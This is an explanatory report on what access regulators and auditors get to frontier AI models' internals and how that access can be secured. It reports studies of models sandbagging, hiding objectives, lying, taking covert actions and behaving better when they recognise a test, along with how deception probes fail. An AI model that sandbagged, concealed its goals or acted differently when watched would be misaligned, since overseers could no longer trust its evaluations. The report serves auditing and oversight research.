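# Regulator and auditor access to the internals of frontier AI models, and what tiered and delayed access in financial markets shows

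## What access to a frontier model consists of

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes models no more than a year behind the state of the art. Many developers keep their frontier models on their own servers and sell only the use of them. Regulators and outside auditors therefore depend on the developer for most of what they learn about how a model works and how carefully the developer tested it.

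"Access" means what a developer lets regulators and auditors see. Developers limit it because what an auditor sees may leak or help a rival. Banks and securities firms have had a similar worry for decades, since their supervisors see a great deal of confidential business, so financial regulation is a natural place to look for solutions. In both fields, outsiders need to see enough to do their job without giving anyone an advantage.

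### What a developer guards

A model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and the code that runs it. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report on protecting weights from theft, calls them "the learnable parameters that encode the core intelligence of an AI". During training, the developer's computers adjust the weights repeatedly until the model's outputs come close to what the developer wants. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training, and a series of checkpoints lets a tester trace how an ability or an unwanted behavior developed.

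Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes as it turns a user's question into an answer. They change with each question, while the weights stay the same. Before producing each word or piece of a word, the model also assigns every candidate a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. Ordinary users see the resulting text but not the activations, scores or probabilities.

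A customer normally reaches the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software send inputs to the developer's servers and receive outputs. The customer uses the model's weights but doesn't hold a copy of them. The developer can filter what passes through the API or close it.

A developer that hands over a copy of the weights loses all of that control. The weights are the product of the developer's spending on data, computing power and research, and a thief who obtained them would have what RAND calls "the crown jewels of an AI developer's work". *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on models whose developers publish the weights, points out that nobody can recall weights after release, and that users can get round the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient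 for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training.

The public safety argument for keeping auditors away from a model's weights holds whether the developer making it is sincere or protecting its business, but it is mainly an argument against copying the weights. An auditor can inspect a great deal without taking a copy. Inspection can still reveal some of what a copy would, since someone who studies enough output probabilities can work out details of a model's size and architecture.

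### Four kinds of access

Casper and colleagues took their basic vocabulary from software testing and added a category of their own.

With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs to the model and sees only its outputs. An auditor who has this access before release can find a dangerous ability before the public can use it. The developer may also supply a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. The auditor can then tell whether a model that declined to answer a question about a nerve agent was unable to answer or had only been trained to refuse.

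Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as output probabilities or part of the activations. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in a thousand attempts. A black-box auditor who asks a thousand times has about a 37% chance of never seeing it (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). An auditor who sees the output probabilities can calculate the one-in-a-thousand figure directly by multiplying the probabilities of each successive piece of the answer.

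White-box access means full access to a model's weights, activations and architecture. It also gives the auditor gradients, which measure how much an output would change if an input or a weight changed slightly. An auditor trying to break the model's safeguards can use an algorithm that follows the gradient towards inputs that break them, instead of guessing at wordings. Some of these inputs look like gibberish to a person, and Casper and colleagues argue that human testers and black-box searches would probably never find them.

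Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model: source code, training data, internal test results, documents and staff. It is separate from the levels of access to the model itself. An auditor with all the weights could still not know whether the company had released the model after its own staff found a danger. With the training data, an auditor can trace a fault to its source. Researchers who examined widely used public datasets found child-abuse material that earlier users had overlooked.

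Researchers disagree about what these labels cover. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, whereas Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, place it in the light-grey range, along with much of the tracing of concepts through a model's activations. Brundage and colleagues treat access to the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before its answer) as grey-box, though other researchers call it black-box. Brundage and colleagues also count access to training data as white-box, while Casper and colleagues class it as "outside-the-box". A reader therefore learns little from a company's statement that it gave an auditor "grey-box access" unless the company also lists what it provided.

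Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit. It exposes no proprietary code, it is cheap enough to repeat, and the same test still works after the developer changes the system's internals. To decide what further access an auditor needs, they treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, for instance that the system complies with the law, and sets an acceptable rate of false alarms. The access needed then depends on the evidence required to overturn the presumption, and the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to overturn it. For frontier models, the choice of presumption matters most. If the law presumed a model dangerous until shown otherwise, the developer would need to supply the evidence and would have a reason to give auditors access to the model's internals.

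Casper and colleagues argue, in effect, that queries alone can seldom supply that evidence. A finite number of queries can reveal a failure but cannot, without further assumptions, show that there are none. Cen and Alur partly agree. They accept that black-box tests have blind spots and cannot reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice. But they are considering audits that must work across a great many systems, and they doubt that anyone could tailor an inspection to each. That objection is considerably weaker for frontier models, because there are few of them.

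### Access, information and time

Auditors need more than the ability to probe a model deeply. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three dimensions of access.

Model access ranges from no access before release to white-box access. Model information covers the training data, how the developer configures the model for use, the developer's internal evaluations and its safety measures. Disclosure on each can be minimal, substantial or comprehensive. For internal evaluations, minimal disclosure is little more than the company's assurance about what its tests found, while comprehensive disclosure includes full reports and transcripts. The evaluation time frame is how long outside evaluators get, which has sometimes been very short. Evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5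 had about a week.

Greater access on one dimension only partly makes up for limited access on another. An evaluator who can see output probabilities needs fewer trials, which saves some time. But a team with only five days can make little use of a large set of documents, and an evaluator who can only send queries may miss a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour) even with a complete description of the training data.

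Charnock and colleagues use these dimensions to define three access levels, which they match to the different standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Each level includes all the access in the level before it. The classifiers in the table are separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for harmful content.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
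|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought, classifiers switched on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, output probabilities, control over sampling, classifier responses | Full activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines; direct access to classifiers |
| Model information | Topics in the training data, standing instructions to the model, assertions about internal tests, design and performance of safety filters | Configuration of tools and data sources, detailed evaluation methods | Breakdown of datasets, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds, rules on employees' access |
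| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates or low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that hinge on the results |

Although AL1 is described as "minimal information", it requires details of how the safety filters work and four working weeks of testing, so the one-week evaluations of the two Claude models fell short of it. Charnock and colleagues think the frontier companies can already provide AL2, arguing that controlled interfaces and confidentiality agreements can handle the remaining security risks. AL3 was more speculative. They wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box methods on a closed model, and they based its expected benefits on experiments on models with public weights.

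### When a developer can open the door

Access can begin during training. An auditor with checkpoints might catch a problem while the developer can still easily change the training, although findings about a half-trained model may not hold for the finished one.

The next opportunity for access comes before a company uses the model internally. A company can use a model internally without ever selling it, and tests of public products would not cover that model. Brundage and colleagues warn that developers may keep certain dangerous systems in-house.

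By outside evaluation, most people mean access before release, when the findings can still stop or change a launch. Because the findings can also delay a launch, companies keep the evaluation period short. A developer may also keep changing the model after evaluators receive their copy, so the released version may differ from the one they examined.

After release, anyone with an account can test the product, but only through the safety filters and within query limits. Harm may already have begun by then. Privileged access remains useful because the system keeps changing, and Brundage and colleagues think some audit conclusions could become misleading within days or weeks. They propose checking the parts that change faster more often: a deep review of a company's governance once or twice a year, a new review of each major training run or release, and automated monitoring of the model's behaviour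 through the API.

After an incident, investigators need to reconstruct what happened from system logs, records of decisions and interviews. They can do this only if the developer kept the records, so a regulator that wants access after an incident has to decide well in advance what companies must store.

### Who comes in

A regulator acts under a law, and can demand information and punish a firm that withholds it. An auditor checks a company's systems and claims against a standard and reports a conclusion that others can rely on. Cen and Alur distinguish internal auditors, who work for the company, from external auditors, whom the company hires, and third-party auditors, whom it does not hire. Their third parties include regulators and journalists. Brundage and colleagues use "third-party" more loosely, for any independent assessor, including one paid by the developer. When a company announces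 that it has passed a third-party audit, it may therefore have hired the auditor itself.

Government testing bodies fall between regulators and auditors because they are public, but their job is to test models, not to issue licenses or fines. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate models before release and have found safety problems that the developers then fixed. OpenAI and Anthropic have shown both bodies details of how their safeguards work.

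A trusted partner is an organisation chosen by a developer to use a model before its general release. It may report faults, and its experience may be valuable, but it uses the model for its own purposes, so its satisfaction should not count as an audit.

### How access can favour a firm

Access can give some developers an advantage over others, most obviously through leaks. An evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, even under a confidentiality agreement, because people can't forget on demand. Casper and colleagues observe that a developer's own employees may be the greater danger, since rival firms constantly try to recruit them. Brundage and colleagues count it as a benefit of auditing that auditors spread good safety practices from one company to the next, but the same conversations could also spread commercially useful knowledge.

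Voluntary audits can also burden careful developers more than careless ones, who can avoid the expense and delay by not taking part. Brundage and colleagues estimate very roughly that a basic audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, a deeper one lasting several months $1 million or more, and continuous access several million dollars a year. An audit can bring in business by reassuring cautious customers, but whether that outweighs the money and time spent depends on whether customers can tell a thorough audit from a superficial one.

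A company that gets a powerful model before its competitors has a head start in building products on it or using it to repair its own software. Early access to audit findings is also valuable. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full audit report to the developer's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public receives a summary. This protects secrets, but it also lets some people learn of a serious flaw before customers and investors do.

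Finally, access can favour particular auditors. Developers now generally choose their own evaluators, negotiate a confidential contract with each, and sometimes do not disclose who the evaluators are. Brundage and colleagues note that even when an auditor's fee does not depend on the result, the auditor may suspect that its next contract or continued access does. Other professions try to limit this dependence by capping one client's share of an auditor's revenue, often at 10% or 15%. There are so few frontier developers that a specialist firm could hardly stay under such a cap. There are also few experts, and many of them own shares in the companies that need auditing. Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to hold no such shares, and call for progress by the end of 2026 towards ways of paying auditors other than through the companies they inspect.

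## What deeper access lets an auditor find

A regulator that demands deeper access should know what an auditor gains from it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much each increase in access improves a particular audit, and whether more data or computing power could produce the same improvement.

### Trading access against queries and computing power

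Goyal and colleagues built an artificial auditor and varied its access, data and compute. The auditor is a probe, a small neural network that uses the information available from the audited model to answer the audit question. At the lowest level of access, the probe receives only the model's output. The next level adds the model's scores or probabilities, and further levels add the activations of its hidden layers (those between input and output) one at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output. Data is the number of queries or recorded answers the auditor has, and compute is the size of the probe, counted in parameters (its weights).

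They trained a probe at every combination of the three, 64 times each, with different random starting points and draws of data. The results show how far more of one can make up for less of another. If an auditor with little access and many queries does as well as one with more access and fewer queries, a developer could offer extra queries instead of access to internals. The scores are lower bounds, since a better probe might score higher with the same resources.

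One task was to measure unfairness in 1,650 small classifiers, programs that gave a yes-or-no answer from five numbers. One of the five marked which of two groups a case belonged to. The auditor had to estimate the fairness gap:

gap = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0|

Each probe received between 4 and 100 queries with the model's responses. More queries cut the average error of the estimate by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe was large enough to use them, and a larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. Deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the information. The auditor's main problem is having too few of them. An auditor checking whether a hiring model favours men needs to run many applications through it and has little use for its activations.

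Internals mattered far more when the developer might be cheating. In this task, the auditor sent a query and a dishonest developer returned the model's answer to a different input. Goyal and colleagues made the swap hard to spot by choosing the closest input that got the opposite answer with similar confidence. The auditor had to tell real answers from swapped ones for classifiers it had never seen.

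They scored the results by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A detector gives each answer a suspicion score, and its user picks a threshold above which to raise an alarm. A lower threshold catches more false answers but also flags more honest ones. The curve plots the share of false answers caught against the share of honest answers wrongly flagged, for every threshold. The area under it is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen false answer higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

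A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is a lie, and at the chosen threshold a detector catches 90% of lies and flags 5% of honest replies. Out of 100,000 replies, it would catch 90 of the 100 lies and wrongly flag 4,995 honest replies, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct.

When the probe saw only yes-or-no answers, its AUROC was about 0.50, no better than chance, however many queries and parameters it had. A "yes" might be the honest answer from one model and the swapped answer from another, so to catch the swap, the auditor would need to know already how that particular model answers. Adding the raw score behind the answer raised AUROC by 0.08, averaged over all the query and probe sizes, and adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input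 added 0.05, plausibly because it carries traces of the input that later layers have lost. Even with all this access, the average AUROC was only about 0.69, so the auditor would still make many mistakes.

The dishonest developer in this experiment swapped the input but passed on the genuine activations that the swapped input produced. A real developer could try to fake the activations too. Goyal and colleagues expect that to be harder than flipping an answer, because the developer would have to fake many layers at once. An auditor who can run the model directly avoids the problem, because the developer doesn't relay the query or the answer.

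Lie detection was the only task that used language models. It used four, all with public weights, ranging from a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model to a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a public dataset. A user asked whether a simple statement was true, and the model was separately instructed either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been instructed to deceive and gave the wrong answer about a statement it otherwise got right. The probe was given the question and the reply but not the instruction.

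With 3,000 transcripts, the probes averaged an AUROC of 0.86 when given only the reply's text and 0.90 when also given its word probabilities. With the hidden layer nearest the output, they averaged 0.98, or 0.92 with only 100 transcripts. Adding that layer therefore helped slightly more than increasing the data thirtyfold. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, and using a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. This should encourage developers that want to reveal as little as possible, because one layer of activations is much less than a copy of the weights.

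The averages hide large differences between models. A small probe that saw only the reply text scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Google's Gemma. Access to all the sampled layers added 0.21 on Mistral and 0.08 on Gemma. On Mistral, using 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers gave a higher score than using 100 transcripts with one hidden layer (0.88 against 0.85). If a regulator based an access rule on tests of a single model, the rule could be badly wrong for the next one.

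All these scores are for the kind of lie the probes were trained on. Goyal and colleagues also tested the probes on three unfamiliar kinds. In the first, a model told a user who had announced a harmful purpose that it didn't know the answer. In the second, it gave such a user a different answer from its usual one. In the third, it described itself as the opposite of what it normally claims to be. With full access, meaning all the sampled hidden layers but not the weights, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On the second kind of lie, the full-access probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing (0.49 and 0.47) and worse than probes given only text and word probabilities (0.57 and 0.56). More training data also made the full-access probes slightly worse on average, perhaps because they learned the peculiarities of one kind of lie.

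Access to internals still helped with unfamiliar lies. In every case where Goyal and colleagues report both scores, the probe with all the layers beat the text-only probe, which performed poorly from the start. But a score of 0.99 on a benchmark gives an auditor little assurance that a probe will detect a kind of deception nobody has yet recorded.

### Searching for something hidden

Unlike someone using a lie detector, auditors of a frontier model often don't know what they are looking for. Researchers have simulated this situation with auditing games, in which one team plants something in a model and other teams try to find it.

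In 2025 Samuel Marks and co-authors ran an auditing game in which four teams looked for a language model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the scoring used to train it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team limited to the API did not.

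Four teams are too few to show how much access helps. If one team was bound to fail and access made no difference, there was still a one-in-four chance that it would be the API team. That team may also have been less skilled than the others. And because the deeper access included both weights and training data, regulators can't tell from the result which of them to demand. The game does show that people with deep access can find a planted objective without knowing beforehand what it is.

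*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models to test how often auditors would wrongly accuse them. A sandbagging model conceals what it can do, for instance by failing a test of dangerous abilities that it could pass. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI gave a small team five models, two of which were sandbagging. The team worked for 160 person-hours with transcripts, prompts and probes of the activations. It identified one sandbagger, missed the other and accused all three harmless models. The probes had correctly pointed to the sandbagger that the team identified, but they also raised false alarms over odd, harmless habits that the opposing team had trained into the models, such as double negatives, so the auditors had trouble knowing which readings to trust.

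The team then received another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and its score rose to two out of five. Training was more useful than that score suggests, because a single correct demonstration of the test task was enough to bring every sandbagging model up to its full ability. Some innocent models improved too, so improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. But a regulator deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release mainly needs to know what it can do, and fine-tuning can reveal that even when it remains unclear whether the model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues warn that their models may have been easier to unlock than one that sandbags in pursuit of its own goal. They had one auditing team and ten models, including those from a practice game, and give no error rates.

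Human teams are scarce and can play each auditing game only once, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 models, among them constant flattery and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses about the planted behaviour after each investigation. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using any internals. It had a second AI model write many varied text fragments, let the target continue them outside the usual chat format, and gave the agent the continuations.

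Tools that read or altered activations raised an auditing agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit. On the models trained most effectively not to confess, the agent did slightly worse with these tools. On one model with a hidden scepticism about AI regulation, a tool that breaks activations down into recognisable concepts raised the agent's success from 1 of 16 runs to 8, but two black-box tools each raised it to 15.

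These results suggest that an auditor with more access won't always find more. This was partly because the agent neglected some useful tools and followed false leads from others, and Sheshadri and colleagues think that more capable agents may narrow the gap. They also caution that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise by themselves. Their successful black-box tools still need a developer's help, because an ordinary chat window doesn't let a user continue raw text or set the first words of the model's answer.

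### Models that recognise a test

Another argument for internals starts from evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is undergoing a test. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests frontier models for deception, makes the case in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Frontier models can sometimes tell a test from real use.
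2. Some of them behave better when they think they are in a test.
3. They do not always mention this in their chain of thought.
4. With access to the internals, an evaluator can detect or suppress the recognition even when the text gives no sign of it.
5. Outside evaluators therefore need white-box access to judge whether a model would deceive people or escape human control after release.

Models very likely recognise tests. During evaluations, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark all wrote that they might be being tested.

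As evidence of the change in behaviour, Apollo Research cites an experiment it ran with OpenAI on the model o3. The researchers edited the model's chain of thought and measured how often it took covert actions. Removing reasoning about being in a test raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such reasoning lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Both changes were in the expected direction, so the reasoning probably affected the behaviour. But the researchers only needed to edit the chain of thought, so the experiment doesn't by itself justify giving anyone access to the activations.

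How much deeper access adds depends on how often a model recognizes a test without saying so. Anthropic examined the activations of its model Claude Mythos Preview and found unspoken recognition at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for recognition that the model put into words. Using a different method, which translates activations into written descriptions, it found signs of unspoken recognition 16% of the time. These are a developer's measurements of its own models, and they are valid only if the methods for reading activations work. Apollo Research says that evaluators must "act under the assumption that evaluation awareness is always present", which may be a sensible precaution but goes well beyond what these figures support.

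The fourth premise is the easiest to challenge. Apollo Research holds that a signal in the activations is harder to train away than one in the outputs. The obvious objection is that probes of internals generalise poorly, and the fall from 0.99 to 0.67 is only part of the evidence. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), a probe that is almost perfect on familiar data can do worse than chance on other data. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) cites work in which deception probes often flagged fiction and role-play, which suggests they may have learned to tell factual from creative writing. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained only on neutrally worded examples failed after trivial changes. Some of its probes detected that a model had been told to deceive, but not whether it had succeeded. An evaluator therefore cannot rule out deception just because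 a probe doesn't detect it.

Better training can fix some of this. In the same experiments, training on examples in four writing styles was enough for probes to work on new styles. *Telling FIBS* (2026) used a very diverse collection of falsehoods and reports effective detection on unfamiliar tasks, including long transcripts of possible sabotage. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) had an AI model choose the activation patterns most likely to carry over to new cases, and trained probes on those alone. On a small Llama model, this closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and the best achievable one in a test about insider trading, but only 25% in a test about sandbagging. The second result is discouraging because sandbagging is one of the things an evaluator most needs to detect.

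Reading transcripts also misses some lies. *The Geometry of Lies* reports that the best overall lie detector on Liars' Bench was an AI model that only read the conversation, but that it could not detect lies that depended on what the speaker knew. If a model says it doesn't know how to make a toxin, for example, the statement alone doesn't show whether that is true.

The reply about probes doesn't address Apollo Research's request for steering, which means altering a model's activations while it runs. An evaluator could suppress the internal pattern associated with being in a test and watch what the model then does. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and found some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour. The evidence is the model's behaviour, so the evaluator doesn't need a universal lie detector. Steering can create misleading evidence, though. When Sheshadri and colleagues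 steered their models towards honesty, the models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. An evaluator would have to check, perhaps by steering in an unrelated direction, that the intervention had not caused the misbehaviour.

Apollo Research would receive the access it recommends, and it wrote the piece with AVERI, the organisation of Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. Its most persuasive request holds up despite that conflict of interest: outside evaluators should have access equivalent to what the company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that outsiders don't need it. If Anthropic had to steer Mythos Preview before it could trust its own results, an outside evaluator who can't steer the model is less able to check them.

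### How strong a conclusion access can support

Brundage and colleagues use four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to grade how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, while Charnock and colleagues use levels AL1 to AL3 to grade the access itself.

An AAL-1 audit gives "limited assurance". It typically covers one system and lasts a few weeks to a few months. Even that is longer than the six days that outside researchers had at OpenAI to investigate its agents' break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. The auditor tests several versions of the system through the API, can see the chain of thought and output scores, and takes most of the company's statements on trust. The auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. It could not rule out that the company has a more dangerous system elsewhere, or that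 someone could bring out the ability with cleverer methods.

An AAL-2 ("moderate assurance") audit takes months. The auditor gets grey-box access to important systems, reads safety documents and samples of the training logs, and interviews staff in several departments. It reruns some of the company's own tests and checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. This should expose carelessness and cherry-picked results. The auditor still assumes that its samples are typical and that the company is not actively deceiving it.

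An auditor needs AAL-3 to drop most of that trust. This level involves several years of continuous oversight, white-box access to every model and the authority to examine any part of the company. It also includes compute accounting, a record of how the company uses its computing power, which would have a gap if the company hid a large training run. AAL-4 is for cases where even a well-resourced and determined cheat must not succeed, such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China. Several independent teams would inspect without notice and test the hardware for tampering.

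In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately. They thought that, with enough investment, AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026, AAL-3 possibly in early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly in late 2027. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

Much of the difference between these levels is unrelated to seeing inside a model. White-box access to one model does not prevent what Brundage and colleagues call the "abstraction error", in which an auditor correctly assesses what they examined but misjudges the company's risk, for instance because an internal version of the model has wider permissions.

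Brundage and colleagues support the levels with argument and comparisons with other industries, but they don't measure how often an AAL-2 audit would catch a careless developer. The experiments also suggest that a single ranking of levels is too simple for choosing model access. Access to hidden layers greatly improved the detection of familiar lies but barely improved the fairness audits, so a regulator would do better to choose access based on the question it wants answered.

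### Matching access to the question

In the table, "experiment" means that researchers tested that type of access on models whose true condition they already knew, usually small or deliberately altered ones. None of these experiments varied when the auditor got access, so every entry in the last column is based on argument rather than experiment.

| Audit question | Least access that seems sufficient | Basis for the access entry | Latest useful moment (argument) |
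|---|---|---|---|
| Does the system treat two groups differently on average? | Black-box, with plenty of queries | Experiment on small classifiers | Before the system affects people, and again after major changes |
| Are the answers the developer reports really the model's? | Grey-box: raw scores at least, preferably early hidden layers too | Experiment on small classifiers; detection stayed imperfect | During the audit, before anyone relies on the answers |
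| Is the model telling a familiar kind of lie? | Grey-box: one hidden layer near the output | Experiment on four language models | Before release |
| Is the model telling an unfamiliar kind of lie? | No level has proved sufficient | Experiment, with poor results even with many hidden layers | Before release |
| Does the model have a hidden objective or habit? | Black-box with control over the text format finds some; no level is reliable | Experiment, with conflicting results | Before the company relies on the model internally |
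| What can the model do if it stops holding back? | Fine-tuning on the test task | Experiment on models trained to sandbag | Before the decision to release |
| Does the model behave better because it recognises a test? | Editing of the chain of thought; activations and steering if the recognition is unspoken | Experiment for editing; mainly argument for giving outsiders the rest | Before release |
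| How dangerous is the model without its safeguards? | Black-box, with a helpful-only version | Argument | Before internal use, if theft or misuse by staff is a concern |
| Do customers get the model that the auditor examined? | Grey-box, with some continuous monitoring | Argument | From release onwards |
| Did the company follow its own safety rules? | Outside-the-box: decision records and interviews | Argument | Before release to affect the launch; later if the records survive |
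| Has the company concealed a training run? | Outside-the-box: full compute accounting | Argument | During the run, before anyone uses the model |

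## Inspecting a model without taking a copy of it

An auditor can read a model's activations, steer it or fine-tune it without taking a copy of the weights. Developers have good reason to insist on this, because copies can leak. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, give the example of LLaMA, a language model that Meta sent to approved researchers in February 2023. The full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

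If the weights stay on the audited company's machines, either the auditor or the auditor's software has to go there. The auditor then has to trust those machines, so newer arrangements try to protect both the auditor and the company.

### A room at the developer's office

In the simplest arrangement, the auditor sits at a company computer, runs tests on the company's servers and leaves with notes that staff have checked. With enough permission, the auditor can learn anything the company's own researchers can.

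Charnock and colleagues list precautions that other industries already use, such as screening and escorting visitors, keeping sensitive documents in a reading room, and issuing temporary accounts that expire automatically. These measures keep files in the building, but visitors can still remember what they saw. The precautions mainly require staff time, and Charnock and colleagues note that the employees who know how to set them up may be too busy.

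Tlaie and Farrell consider on-site evaluation the most secure format but "currently unfeasible". Governments may regard foreign inspectors as spies, and AI has no counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. These obstacles are a reason to doubt compulsory international inspections, but a company can still invite an auditor, and Tlaie and Farrell recommend voluntary visits in the meantime. Outside evaluators have already worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI, under contracts that cover staff and publication. On-site work is therefore past the pilot stage, although being on-site doesn't guarantee access to activations.

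### Sending the analysis to the model

The auditor can send a program to the developer's server instead of travelling. The program might run 10,000 prompts through the model, record the activations of one layer and use a probe for deception to score each prompt. The auditor first tests the program on a public model. The server then checks that the program uses only permitted operations, runs it on the real model and returns the scores. When an auditor can run any process this way without copying the weights, Tlaie and Farrell call the access "de facto white-box".

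Researchers already use a tool called NNsight to write programs that inspect a model's internals, and the National Deep Inference Fabric, a US research service, runs them on large models with public weights. But as of January 2026, the approach had no known track record on closed models, which matter most to regulators and auditors. Running 10,000 prompts should add little to the computing a company already does for a large public product. The larger burden would be the engineering time needed to build the interface and secure it against hostile programs.

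### RUSI's matrix applied to 10,000 prompts

A developer could start judging what such a request puts at risk with the Access–Risk Matrix, which Hurel and colleagues drew up for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. It rates eight kinds of access against seven security risks and one outcome, "weaponisation", which means using the model to do real harm. A "high" rating means the access is a primary means of attack, and the attack would be much harder without it. "Medium" means the access helps an attacker considerably, and "low" means it contributes little or indirectly.

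The request for activations on 10,000 prompts falls under two kinds of access, because the auditor both sends queries and reads the model's internals. The last column lists controls that Hurel and colleagues recommend.

| Risk | Reading internals | Sending queries | Suitable controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | High | Medium | An environment that blocks exports; session logs |
| Reconstruction of how the developer built it | Medium | Low | An interface limited to the agreed test; review of query patterns |
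| Tampering with the model | Not applicable | Not applicable | None needed for read-only access |
| Bypassing its safeguards | Medium | High | A time limit; agreed rules for disclosing weaknesses |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Medium | Vetting of the evaluators |
| Accidental exposure | High | Low | Tools that detect leaking data; security training |
| Stolen login details | Medium | Medium | Hardware security keys; minimal permissions |
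| Access that outlasts the audit | Not applicable | Medium | Login details that expire automatically |

The high rating for theft is too harsh for this request. The matrix puts activations and weights in the same category, and the rating mainly reflects the danger of someone copying the weights, which this program never returns. Hurel and colleagues describe their ratings as indicative and say they may change with context. A developer that took the higher rating in each row would count three high risks and might well refuse.

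For this request, the risk of theft depends mostly on how much data leaves the company. Suppose each of the 10,000 prompts is 500 tokens long, and the model represents each token with 10,000 two-byte numbers per layer. The activations then take up 100 gigabytes for one layer and 10 terabytes for a hundred layers, which is five times the size of a trillion-parameter model stored at the same precision. A company that allowed transfers that large could hardly rely on a limit on outgoing data to prevent theft of the weights. Sending out only one two-byte score per prompt would take 20 kilobytes.

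The matrix has no category for an auditor's analysis code running beside the model. The nearest category is tools connected to the model, for which Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of lasting access as high because an attacker could return through a backdoor in a tool. If the auditor also wanted to steer the model, the request would count as writing to its internals, which they rate as high risk for tampering, bypassed safeguards, weaponisation and lasting access. Those ratings make sense for permanent changes to the weights, but steering does not change the stored model.

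The matrix is more useful for starting a negotiation than for settling it. It draws on 39 experts, published research and known incidents, but Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some threats are hypothetical. Google supported the project. The project excluded access by government regulators, who have legal powers and duties of secrecy that a private evaluator lacks.

### When results reveal trade secrets

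Developers object that an auditor can learn how they built a model from the results alone. For detailed results, they are right. A language model typically computes its logits, the scores for every candidate next word, by multiplying its final activations by a fixed table of weights:

logits = W × h

Here h is the list of final activations and W is the table. If h has 10,000 numbers and the vocabulary has 100,000 candidates, the 100,000 logits can vary in only 10,000 independent ways. Someone who collects a little over 10,000 complete sets of logits can use linear algebra to find that number, which is the model's width. Charnock and colleagues cite 2024 work in which Nicholas Carlini and co-authors recovered such details from output probabilities. An auditor who has the raw activations can find the width by counting them.

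The best approach is for the interface to return only what the audit question requires. For example, an auditor looking for familiar kinds of lie needs a probe's score for each prompt, but not the raw activations. The auditor can train the probe inside the interface by sending in labelled examples. The developer would have to limit the number of probes, because an auditor with unlimited probes could design one to return the first activation, another to return the second, and so on until they had them all.

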